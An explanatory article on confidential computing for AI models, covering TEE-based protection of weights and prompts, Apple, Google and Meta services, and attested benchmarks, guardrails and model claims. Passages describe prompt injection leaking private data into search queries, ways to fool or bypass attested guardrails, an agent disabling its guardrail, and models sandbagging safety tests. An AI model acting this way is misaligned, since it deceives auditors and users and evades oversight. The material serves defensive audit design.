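The key service can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret the top two of RAND's five security levels for model weights as effectively requiring this arrangement. It is awkward in practice because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a key kept in one is lost when the TEE stops running.

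The list of approved measurements also needs maintenance. If the company fixes a bug in its program but leaves the old version on the list, an attacker can start the old version, which still produces a valid attestation, and use the bug to read the weights. Outdated firmware poses the same risk. Google Cloud's *Release notes* record a vulnerability in Intel TDX firmware in February 2026 and another affecting its SEV-SNP machines in April. The service must also refuse any TEE in debug mode, because the operator can inspect what it does.

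For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected until a server has to load the weights. Even then, a thief can copy the encrypted weights and wait for someone to break the encryption or steal the key.

### Bringing in the GPU

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish GPUs and other AI accelerators that have their own protection from those that rely on the CPU for it.

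An accelerator with its own protection isolates its memory, turns off debugging tools and performance counters, and signs a report about itself. In the strictest design, only the accelerator can decrypt the prompt and the weights. The CPU just passes on encrypted data, so it does not need a TEE. The alternative uses a TEE on each chip. The CPU's TEE decrypts the data, re-encrypts them with a key it shares with the accelerator, and sends them to it. Meta's system works this way, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. The software in the CPU's TEE has access to all the decrypted data, so it is part of the TCB.

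The other approach connects the CPU's TEE to an accelerator that lacks these features. The CPU or the hypervisor blocks all other programs from using the accelerator, or the designer treats the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as one protected unit. This works with a wider range of chips, but data travel between the CPU and the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the approach "is not airtight". It may be good enough against an administrator who attacks through software, but it is a poor choice against someone who can attach equipment to the machine.

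### Speed, and models too large for one GPU

Much of the extra work in confidential mode comes from encrypting the traffic between the CPU and the GPU. A typical exchange with a language model is only a few kilobytes of text, and the weights move to the GPU once, when the server starts. This helps explain why Asad and Grunseid measured such a small loss of throughput on Blackwell machines. A workload that keeps moving large amounts of data between the two chips should slow down more.

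In long conversations, erasing the data may cost more than encrypting them. A language model produces intermediate results as it reads a conversation, and a server normally keeps them for the next message. Meta's servers discard them after each request, and the phone sends the whole conversation again every time. If each turn adds 500 tokens (short pieces of text), a ten-turn conversation contains 5,000 tokens, but the server has to read

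500 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 27,500 tokens

or 5.5 times as many. The total cost rises by less than that, because models read text more cheaply than they write it.

Protection is weaker when a model needs many GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, while an H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. The model would have to be split across at least 13 H100s, which would constantly exchange intermediate results derived from users' prompts.

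Those results travel over NVIDIA's NVLink connections, which Blackwell GPUs encrypt but H100s do not. Meta, whose system uses H100s, acknowledges that someone could intercept user data on these connections. It relies partly on the link's speed and on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping it. This is a reasonable defence against a technician but not against a state. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the connections between accelerators out of their design.

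Customers who rent confidential GPUs may not get several at once. Google Cloud offers its confidential H100s on a machine type with a single GPU, according to its *From clicks to clusters*. A newer machine type, in preview since June 2026, also has a single GPU, an RTX PRO 6000. Google Cloud lists the newer type's CPU protection as AMD SEV, the early generation that assumes the hypervisor is not malicious.

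### Systems in use

Apple, Google and Meta all run services of this kind for consumers, mainly to protect the user's data rather than the model.

**Apple Private Cloud Compute** handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out any interface that would let the company's staff bypass the protection, even during a severe outage. The service originally ran only on Apple's chips, but in June 2026 Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would also run on Google Cloud, with Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, specify Blackwell GPUs and describe open-source software for the host machines.

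Apple adds protections beyond the TEE at Google Cloud. It treats the host's firmware and operating system as part of the TCB and promises to open them to inspection as well. It also keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware in the service. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation must trace back to at least two independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's key would not be enough to pass off a fake machine. Apple said it would phase in all the protections over a summer preview period. The announcement is about user data, and in it Apple does not separately promise to hide the model's weights from Google.

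Outsiders can examine Apple's system more closely than the others. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) lists tools for the version on Apple chips that let researchers inspect each release, check the public log, and run and modify the software on a Mac. Apple promised equally deep access to the version on Google Cloud, including live machines in a research mode.

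**Google Private AI Compute** supports features on Pixel phones, such as Magic Cue's suggestions and the Recorder app's summaries. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes AMD-based TEEs for the ordinary servers. The Gemini models run on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, in a hardened platform whose protection Google calls comparable to a typical TEE's.

Google therefore supplies the AI chips and the software, and its own internal service decides which servers are genuine. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) at the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design for Google in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. They found strong protection against rogue employees but concluded that Google as an organisation could still expose user data. They consider this unavoidable because whoever builds the chips can always add a way to copy data out of them.

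**Meta Private Processing** began with WhatsApp's message summaries and writing suggestions. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that it now also runs WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, and Pogorelec's *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (2026) reports that Meta is extending it to AI glasses. The phone accepts only software whose hash appears in a log that the network company Cloudflare maintains. Researchers whom Meta considers eligible can get the binaries. They cannot get the model weights or the system prompts (the standing instructions to the model), although the log includes hashes of both.

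| System | What it hides, and from whom | Hardware | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Requests, from Apple's staff and from Google Cloud | Apple chips; from 2026 also Intel TDX and NVIDIA Blackwell | Binaries, some source code, a public log, and a copy that runs on a Mac |
| Google Private AI Compute | Requests, from Google's employees, though not from Google acting as a whole | AMD SEV-SNP and Google TPUs | Hashes of the binaries; as of November 2025, only auditors whom Google admits can check more |
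| Meta Private Processing | Messages, from Meta, WhatsApp and the relay companies | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 | Binaries, for eligible researchers; only hashes of models and system prompts |

In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, worry less about AI features that run entirely on the user's device. When a message stays on the phone, its confidentiality does not depend on anyone's attestation. The companies present their services as a substitute for on-device processing when the phone is not powerful enough.

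### What leaks while the hardware works

Anderson and colleagues found that Google's system did not pad messages, so an observer could work out the length of each request and reply. Length alone rarely reveals much, but it can when there are few possible messages. For example, if an app asks the model to label an email "urgent" or "not urgent", the length of the encrypted reply reveals the label. Padding both replies to the same length prevents this.

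The timing of requests is harder to hide. If a phone requests a summary whenever a call ends, an observer can tell when the user's calls end. Traffic between servers can also reveal information. Some of Meta's models classify what users send, and Meta says it hides the size of that traffic so that its own staff cannot infer the results.

**Outside services.** A model inside a TEE may need a web search to answer a question about the news. In Meta's system, the model writes a search query based on the conversation. The query leaves the TEE as plain text and goes through Meta's ordinary servers to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, does not attach the user's identity, and lets the user read the queries or turn search off.

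Those limits still allow 500 characters per prompt, enough for a name and a diagnosis. Prompt injection is another risk. Someone could hide instructions in a message or web page that might cause the model to put private details into a query. Meta says in its threat model that prompt injection exposes nothing to outside parties because its features share no data with anyone. That is hard to reconcile with web search, and elsewhere in the same guide Meta gives prompt injection as a reason for limiting the number of queries. Meta also relies on its system prompts to limit the personal detail in queries, but outsiders cannot check this because those prompts are private.

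Engineers need logs and crash reports to diagnose failures, but an error message can easily contain part of a user's request. Meta builds a list of permitted message patterns into the measured image, and once the TEE is ready for users, only application log messages that match the list may leave it. Meta's crash reports omit sections of memory that the software cannot identify, since these might hold user data.

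Google turns off core dumps, the copies of a program's memory that a system saves after a crash. Anderson and colleagues noticed that Google's crash tool still displayed the programs' error output, and they asked Google to show that this output never contains private data. Google replied that it strips everything except fixed text from log messages wherever its software handles user data. Meta's attestation covers its filter, which is an advantage because weakening the filter would change the measurement. Google relies more on its internal code review and release controls to catch such a change.

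A user who asks a model enough questions can train another model to imitate the answers, or try to infer properties of the weights from them. A TEE can't prevent this, because the service has to return answers to its users. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include defences against such extraction among the requirements for a confidential model, but something other than the TEE has to provide them.

An ordinary service can look for suspicious patterns across a user's requests, but a confidential service has deliberately given up the ability to read or link them. It can still limit the number of requests, as Google and Meta do with the anonymous credentials described below, and run filters inside a TEE, as Google does to check answers against its policies. But if the system erases each request after answering, a filter can judge only one request at a time, so it may miss an attempt to copy a model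 through thousands of harmless-looking questions.

### Keeping an attacker from choosing the victim

Suppose an attacker has broken the protection of one server out of 1,000, and the server still passes attestation. An attacker who can direct a particular politician's requests to that server can read all of them. If the system chooses servers at random, each request has a 0.1% chance of landing there. Apple's goal, which it calls non-targetability, is that an attacker who wants one user's data should have to attack the whole system. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's assessment of Apple's design, says that nobody had applied this idea to machine learning before and that it also reduces the damage from leaky hardware.

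Random choice has limits. The chance that at least one of a user's requests reaches the bad server is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

for n requests, which comes to about 10% after 100 requests and 63% after 1,000. The attacker will eventually catch something from a frequent user. So the system also has to prevent the attacker from finding out whose request it has caught.

Google and Meta use similar methods to separate a user's identity from the request:

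1. The phone proves to a login server that it is genuine and receives an anonymous credential. In Google's version, the phone scrambles a random token before the server signs it and unscrambles it afterwards. The signature remains valid, but the server cannot recognise the token when it sees it again.
2. The phone encrypts its request and sends it through a relay that another company runs. Meta uses Fastly, and Google uses Cloudflare and Fastly. The relay knows the phone's network address but cannot read the request. The AI company receives the request without the address.
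3. The AI company's system checks the credential and picks a server without knowing who the user is.

If Meta could give one user a special encryption key for this process, it could recognise that user's requests by the key. A third party therefore distributes the keys, and the phone checks its credentials against them.

Some of Meta's features use the relay only while choosing a server and then connect directly to that server, which can reveal the user's network address to Meta. For these features, Meta relies on random selection, a minimum number of servers to choose from, and strict limits on retries. Without those limits, an attacker could keep breaking the connection until the phone happened to choose a compromised server.

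The relay protects users only if its operator does not cooperate with the AI company. Anderson and colleagues point out that Google and a relay company could work together to match requests to users. This would break their contract and, if it became public, damage both companies, but a court order might require it.

Timing is a more practical weakness. If only one phone logs in during a given period and one request arrives just afterwards, Google can guess that the phone sent the request. Someone who regularly uploads large documents is also easier to recognise. Google answers that so many people use the system at once that it is hard to tell their requests apart. This probably protects typical users at busy times, but it protects people with unusual habits less. Anderson and colleagues rated the overall risk as medium, and Google said it was working on a fix.

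### No lasting record

Only the user's device needs to check the attestation, and it can delete the attestation once the conversation ends. WhatsApp users can choose to save a report that includes the attestation, but the servers keep neither the request nor the answer. The public logs list the software that Apple, Google or Meta has released for these services, but not individual computations. An auditor who later wanted to know which model had answered a certain question, or how many questions it had answered, would find no record on the servers.

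The user also does not need to know what else the company runs. If the TEE works, the prompt stays private even if the next rack is training an undeclared model. Similarly, a company protecting its weights needs to know where the decrypted copies are, but not what the cloud provider's other customers are doing. An attestation describes one TEE, and keeping a secret inside that TEE does not require information about the rest of the data centre.

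## Proving that a stated computation was run

The confidential services described above keep no record of which model gave which answer. An auditor needs such a record, and a TEE can produce one if its program puts evidence about the model, input and output into the small block of data that the hardware signs along with the measurement.

### From a hash of code to a claim about a model

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, write the computation as

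r = f(x, s)

where f is a public program, x a public input, s a secret input and r the result. In the running case, f could be a test program, x the questions, s the company's weights and r the score. The TEE hashes f as it loads, which gives the measurement m. At the end of the run, f computes

d = Hash(x, r)

and the hardware signs m and d together. The verifier receives x, r and the signed report, and makes three checks:

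1. It follows the signature's certificates up to the chip vendor or cloud provider. This rules out a report that the prover invented or altered.
2. It computes the measurement of f from the public source code and compares the result with m. This rules out a modified program.
3. It hashes the x and r it received and compares the result with d. This rules out an input or result that someone swapped after the run.

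The third check depends on the second. Any program can have the hardware sign any data, so d is an accurate record only because the code of f, which the verifier can read, computes d from the actual input and result.

None of these checks concerns s, so the company could have loaded any model. For a claim about a particular model, f must hash the secret as well:

d = Hash(x, Hash(s), r)

The hash of a large set of weights reveals nothing useful about them. A short secret, such as a one-line system prompt, is less safe, because someone could hash likely guesses until one matches. The program can prevent this by adding a long random value to the secret before hashing it. If the list of hashes is too long for the signed block, the program can hash the whole list, put that hash in the block, and send the list along with the report.

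The program must also hash exactly the data it uses. If it hashes a file on the operator's disk and later reopens it, the operator can replace the file in between. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by reading each file into protected memory once and hashing it during that read.

A prover can rerun a test and keep the best result. The earlier defence against this relied on the auditor choosing the random seed, but the auditor may not be present when the computation runs. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests a timestamp for most reports. For a model's answers, it suggests that the verifier publish nonces that expire, which limits the prover to the attempts it can make before one does.

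### A benchmark that users can check

Attestable Audits, the design by Schnabl and colleagues for running benchmarks in TEEs, connects a safety test to the answers that users later receive. It has six security goals:

- **Model verifiability:** the attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code.
- **Audit verifiability:** the attestation ties each result to an approved version of the test.
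- **Confidentiality:** the company's weights and the auditor's test data both stay secret.
- **Transparency:** the hashes of the TEE's software, the model and the test are public, and anyone can repeat the build.
- **Statelessness:** nothing from one user's session remains for the next.
- **Output verifiability:** a user can check that an answer came from the audited model.

The attackers may control the network, take snapshots of memory, roll back a virtual machine or exploit side channels. Each of the design's three protocols begins with a fresh TEE attesting to a new public key, as in the confidential services above.

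1. **Prepare** is optional. The company sends its full model to the TEE, which quantises it, meaning that it stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. The TEE hashes both versions and signs the two hashes together. The company gets the smaller model back, and the attestation goes into a transparency log, a public append-only record in which anyone can detect later deletions or changes.
2. **Audit** takes the encrypted model from the company and the encrypted test code and questions from the auditor. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops malicious code in the model or the test from interfering with the TEE's own program. It publishes one combined result with an attestation and shuts down.
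3. **Inference** serves the users. A TEE downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own, so a user can see the test result before sending a prompt. The company then loads the model, and the TEE shuts down if the hash is wrong. With each answer, the TEE signs the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

A user who receives a harmful answer can show this last attestation to a regulator as evidence that the test missed something. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that, after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court that the model driving it had been audited.

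Their pseudocode for the audit contains an error. According to the text, the attestation binds the result to the model and the test, but in the pseudocode the TEE signs only the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the result separately. If someone implemented it literally, the operator, who carries messages out of the TEE, could replace a score of 51% with 95% and the attestation would still be valid. Adding the result to the signed data fixes the problem.

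The prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, so its users have to trust AWS. It uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits per weight. Schnabl and colleagues gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). They also ran the same prompts on two ordinary machines and on a GPU without a TEE.

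| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary machine, 4 cores | Ordinary machine, 8 cores | NVIDIA L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

By Schnabl and colleagues' figures, inference in the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as on the ordinary four-core machine (5.80 / 2.61) and about 48 times as much as on the GPU (5.80 / 0.12). They give the GPU ratio as 21.7, but that number compares the ordinary machine with the GPU (2.61 / 0.12).

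Attestation accounts for very little of this overhead. The enclave is only about 10% slower than an ordinary machine with the same number of cores, but it needs a larger rented machine, which doubles the hourly price. Most of the rest comes from running a language model without a GPU. At these speeds, a test that generates 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with a TEE-capable GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as 5 times. That estimate seems cautious given the small performance loss that Asad and Grunseid measured on Blackwell GPUs.

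Schnabl and colleagues attribute the enclave's lower accuracy to the GPU model's higher precision and different context size, rather than to the TEE. Some of the enclave's replies also contained no readable answer, and excluding them raises its score to 57.4%.

The three CPU runs used the same quantised model, but their scores ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute this to random sampling. With a pass mark of 50%, two runs would have passed and one would have failed, all with equally valid attestations, so a pass mark needs a margin for chance.

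### Proving that a filter ran

Users often deal with AI agents that a stranger runs as an online service. An agent is a program in which a language model plans steps and calls tools. The developer may advertise a guardrail, a filter on what the agent reads, does and writes, and then leave it out or quietly change it without users being able to tell from outside. Jin and colleagues address this threat with Proof-of-Guardrail.

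In this system, f is a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail, and the secret s is the developer's agent with its private instructions. The wrapper loads first, and the TEE measures it. The agent loads afterwards and can reach its language model only through a small server in the wrapper, which intercepts every input, tool call and output and applies the guardrail. The attestation report deliberately does not identify the agent, because it is meant to prove that the guardrail was applied, so the developer can change the agent at any time.

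Jin and colleagues built the system on AWS Nitro Enclaves, using the open-source agent OpenClaw with GPT-5.1 as its language model. As guardrails, they tried Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a tool that picks out factual claims and checks them through web searches.

The guardrails and the agent's responses took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. In the Llama Guard trial, the average response time rose from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. Each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and a user needed about 5 milliseconds to verify it. The rented machine cost 18.5 times as much as the small server that would otherwise have been enough, but still only $0.19 an hour.

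They also simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the agent's response in another 100. Verification detected every change. This confirms that they implemented the checks correctly, but it is an easy test of the design, since any sound use of hashes and signatures would catch such changes.

In the demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token, and the agent advises against it and offers an attestation. The commitment in this version has a gap because the signed data include the response but not the question. A dishonest developer could obtain an attested "Yes, that is safe" for a harmless question and present it as the answer to a dangerous one.

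The language model and Llama Guard both ran on other companies' servers, which the wrapper contacted over the internet. The attestation shows that the wrapper was programmed to send the text to a stated service and act on the reply, but not which model produced the reply. The wrapper can require the service's genuine certificate, which stops an impostor from answering, but the user still has to trust the service itself.

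### Claims about training, data and test scores

AI companies publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's training data, test scores and intended uses. Readers normally have to take them on trust. Duddu and colleagues built Laminator to support such documents with property attestations, which state a fact about a model or dataset as well as identifying the code. Their prototype produces four kinds:

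- A data attestation contains the hash of a dataset and a statistic about it, such as the proportion of women.
- A training attestation contains the hashes of the training data, the training settings, the model's architecture and the finished model.
- An accuracy attestation contains the hashes of the model and the test data, and the score.
- An inference attestation contains the hashes of the model, one input and one output.

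A verifier can join attestations wherever their hashes match. For instance, one attestation might show that model A came from training on dataset B, another that half the people in dataset B are women, and a third that model A scores 86% on test set C. Some links require judgement, such as whether test set C suits the purpose. A trusted organisation can supply those in an ordinary signed certificate.

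The verifier also needs a list of the kinds of claim each program may make. Otherwise, a program that only counts records could issue an accuracy score with a genuine signature. The prototype builds this list into the verifier's software.

Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on Intel SGX with small classifiers, the largest of which had under 15 million parameters. The proof added at most 0.32% to training time, 0.35% to the time for accuracy tests and about 2% to the time for data statistics. It added between 40% and almost 4,000% to the time for single predictions, because an attestation takes about 30 milliseconds and the smallest model takes less than one millisecond to make a prediction.

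One proposal is to attest once to a key that the program creates at startup, then sign each prediction with that key. This reduces the extra time to between 17% and 117% (the paper's table prints these values as ratios, 0.17 to 1.17, in a row labelled as percentages).

Duddu and colleagues write that side-channel leaks of the model and training data do not concern them, because the proof needs only the hardware's attestation key to stay secret. Attesting only once weakens this argument, because the program's own signing key must then stay secret too.

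**Large models.** Chantasantitam and colleagues extend the method to language models on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100. They add attestations for preparing data, fine-tuning, quantisation and whole chat sessions. If the work uses the GPU, the evidence also includes the GPU's own signed report.

Training data can be too large for protected memory. One well-known dataset, the Pile, exceeds 800 gigabytes. The program then fetches records from the operator's disk in random order as it needs them, and the operator could change a record just before the program reads it. The program therefore has to hash each record as it arrives. An ordinary running hash would come out differently for every random order, so a verifier would have no fixed value to compare it with. Chantasantitam and colleagues multiply the hashes instead:

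H = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n) mod p

where p is a 2048-bit prime number. The product is the same in any order. The number beside each record is the position that the program asked for, so H changes if the operator delivers record 7 in response to a request for record 3. The method requires the program to read every record exactly once.

Processing each record in this way takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds. That hardly matters in fine-tuning, where the model takes hundreds of milliseconds per record, but matters a great deal in simple data preparation. The table compares running times inside a TEE with and without the proof. Any dataset an operation uses stays on disk.

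| Operation | Without proof | With proof | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 on the BookCorpus dataset | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Quantising Llama-3.1-8B | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Preparing 1% of BookCorpus | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 60% |
| Single inference with Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
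| A session of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report lower percentages for the same runs because they divide the extra time by the total time, including the proof. By their measure, the single inference, which takes three times as long with the proof, has an overhead of 66%.

Hashing takes about 27 of the extra 29 seconds for that inference, mainly because of the 15 gigabytes of weights. A server can hash the weights once, when it loads the model, because the operator can't change them while they are in protected memory. The session of 50 prompts therefore took about the same extra time as the single inference. A service that attested to every answer separately would still have to generate a report each time, which took 0.7 to 1 second in these experiments.

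*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) lets the owner of a dataset, model or piece of software choose any public program to examine it. The program runs without network access in a confidential virtual machine, under the control of an SGX enclave. The enclave then signs a certificate containing the hashes of the program, its inputs and its outputs. Certifying the score of SmolLM-135M, a very small language model, on the science benchmark GPQA took 65 minutes on an H100. A buyer or regulator can check the certificate long after the machine has shut down, without repeating the test or seeing the model.

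### Silent model substitution

A company might test one model and serve another. It could switch to a cheaper model at busy times, or fine-tune the model after the test and undo some of its safety training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, lists companies lying about which model they serve among the threats that any governance system has to face.

To detect a substituted model, the user's software compares the model hash in the inference attestation with the hash in the published test result. This works only if the company can't later change the published hash to match whatever model it ran.

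*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes how this could work at a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency wants to hide the model and the scoring rules because applicants would otherwise tailor their applications to them. But a rejected applicant wants to know that the agency used the same model and rules for everyone.

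When the agency adopts its policy, it signs the hashes of the model, the rules and the prompt template and puts them in a transparency log. The record of each evaluation contains evidence of the same components, hashes of the application and the output, and a timestamp from an independent authority. An appeals board can then check whether any of these components was substituted without learning how the model scores. Bicakci proposes this design but gives no measurements.

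These comparisons protect only answers that come with an attestation. In the Telegram demonstration, users get one when they ask for it or the agent offers it. A dishonest developer who relays the messages could send those containing the word "attest" to the TEE and all others to an unfiltered copy of the agent. The user's software should therefore reject any answer without an attestation.

Ansari finds that commercial components are already available for 15 of the survey's 20 mechanisms for governing models in use, but rates none of the 20 as adequate against a company or agency with a state's resources.

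### From "this code ran" to "this model is safe"

Duddu and colleagues point out that an attestation guarantees that a computation took place, not that it was correct. If a company trains a model with an algorithm meant to protect people's privacy, the attestation shows that the algorithm's code ran, but a bug in that code could still remove the protection. Similarly, attesting that a safety test was run does not prove that the model is safe.

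An attested test can still be a weak one. Schnabl and colleagues note that 1.78% of ToxicChat consists of jailbreak attempts, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A sample of 500 prompts would contain about nine, so the attested toxicity rate of 2.4% mostly reflects replies to ordinary messages and offers little evidence of how the model responds to determined attackers. The rate also depends on a small automatic classifier to recognise toxic replies.

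Even a perfect score leaves a lot open. Suppose a model fails none of 500 prompts drawn at random from real use. A true failure rate of 0.6% would still produce such a result about one time in twenty, because

(1 − 0.006)^500 ≈ 0.05

At that failure rate, a service handling a million prompts a day would give 6,000 bad answers daily. A model may also deliberately perform badly in a test of dangerous abilities, and the TEE would correctly record the misleading score. Schnabl and colleagues mention such deliberate underperformance as a problem for audits in general.

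A filter can be fooled, and it makes mistakes even when no one is trying to deceive it. In tests by Jin and colleagues on ordinary data, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Loki did better, catching 81% of false statements.

Users can check the measurement only if the guardrail's code is public, so a malicious developer can download the guardrail and experiment until some form of harmful advice gets through. The agent can then give that advice with a valid proof that the guardrail ran. Jin and colleagues warn that their proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". They recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails that researchers regard as best practice, since few users can judge a guardrail from its code. The proof is still useful against a developer who would otherwise have left the guardrail out.

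**Unmeasured parts.** An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might switch off the guardrail after the TEE has measured it. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the developer's secret part to text prompts that the machine cannot execute. This prevents the most direct attack, but the measured wrapper must also be free of bugs that the agent could exploit.

In the grant system, the software that removes hidden instructions from applications runs before the text enters the TEE. It could also remove a paragraph that mattered. The record contains a hash of the original file and another of the cleaned text, but the hashes alone don't prove that the cleaned text came from the original. An auditor has to obtain the original, repeat the cleaning and compare the result with the record.

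Measurements of the outside world pose a similar problem. Akkus and Rimac include a machine's location and energy use in their certificates. They estimate location partly from network delays, which a cloud provider could distort by rerouting traffic. Their estimate of energy use relies partly on the hardware's specifications. The enclave's signature shows that the enclave computed these estimates as stated, but the estimates are no more accurate than their input data.

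The prepare protocol in Attestable Audits allows a company to test a quantised version of a model and serve the full version. The attestation proves that the quantised version came from the full one by a known procedure, but it does not prove that the two behave alike.

Schnabl and colleagues have some evidence that the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Llama behave similarly. In a separate comparison, the two versions scored 56.2% and 57.5%, respectively, on the MMLU questions they answered properly, and gave 12 and 11 toxic replies out of 500. These results are reassuring about average behaviour, but there were too few toxic replies to show whether the two versions fail on the same prompts or how they respond to rare ones. For a safety claim, the auditor should test the exact file that the company serves whenever the hardware allows it.

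Matching weights are still not enough. The Attestable Audits prototype ran its model without tools and at temperatures between 0.1 and 0.3, which make the model's word choices fairly predictable. A company could serve the same weights, with the same hash, at a higher temperature, with instructions that discourage refusals, or with access to a web browser and a bank account. Chantasantitam and colleagues also hash the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model, and Bicakci includes the prompt template. The test report and the inference report both need to cover everything that shapes the answers, including the system prompt, sampling settings and list of tools, and the verifier has to compare all of it.

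## Checking an attestation

A correctly signed attestation can still mislead a verifier who skips a check. Meta hired Trail of Bits to review WhatsApp's Private Processing before launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Several of the worst problems came from what Meta's system left out of its reports and what the phone failed to compare. Trail of Bits did not blame the basic TEE design.

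### The checks in order

A user's phone and an auditor go through the same six checks, but some of the checks need different answers from each.

1. Signature and certificates. The verifier follows the certificates from the attestation key to a root key it already trusts, and should consider who holds that root. A root key held by AWS is of little use to a user who wants to hide prompts from AWS, but it may satisfy an auditor who is checking an AI company that rents from AWS, because AWS is not the party making the claim. A valid chain also proves only that some genuine chip signed. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, WhatsApp's check originally accepted any SEV-SNP processor, so an attacker could have used one compromised elsewhere to pose as the service. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log. (A GPU report needs similar care, since an operator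 might reuse one from another machine.)

2. Firmware version and revocation. WhatsApp's check originally trusted the firmware version stated in the report, and compromised firmware can lie about its version. It now reads the version from AMD's certificate for the chip's key, which the firmware cannot alter. The user's phone needs today's minimum version and today's list of revoked keys. An auditor with a six-month-old report needs the minimum and the list that applied on that day, plus whatever researchers have discovered since.

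3. Nonce. Meta's reports originally contained no random value from the phone. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and connection keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including a random number that the phone sends at the start of each connection. An auditor can often accept a trustworthy date instead, because an old test result is still a result.

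4. Expected measurement. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* explains that one register often combines several components, so an update to any of them changes the value. Suppose a register covers firmware, processor microcode and boot settings. With three firmware versions, four microcode patches and two sets of settings in use, the verifier has to know 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 valid values, and one more firmware version adds eight. A phone has to look up the right value in an instant. An auditor usually has one agreed program and can take a week to work out its measurement.

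5. Source code. Somebody has to trace the expected measurement back to code that leaks nothing (for the user) or computes the stated result (for the auditor).

6. Connection or result. The user needs a report tied to the key that will encrypt the prompt. The auditor needs one tied to the hashes of the model, the inputs and the result.

*confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a journal app that sends heavy work to Microsoft's cloud. Before the app sends a password or any text, it checks AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh signed statement of what the virtual machine booted, and the GPU's evidence against NVIDIA's root keys. Its makers compile the accepted values into the app's open-source release, so they cannot approve new server software without shipping everyone a visible update. If any check fails, the app sends nothing and does not fall back to another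 server.

### What the measurement leaves out

In Meta's system, the virtual machine read a file of environment variables after the hardware had finished measuring. Environment variables are named settings that programs read when they start. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD names an extra library to load into each program. A malicious insider at Meta could have pointed it at a library that copied every message to another server, and the phone would still have received the approved measurement.

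Meta now allows only letters, digits and a few symbols in these variables and rejects dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD. Trail of Bits concludes from this case that developers should either measure any data a TEE loads or treat it as hostile.

Filtering a setting this way works better for keeping messages secret than for proving what was computed. A sampling temperature of 1.2 contains only safe characters and leaks no messages, so a privacy filter can let it through. An auditor still needs to see it in the signed report.

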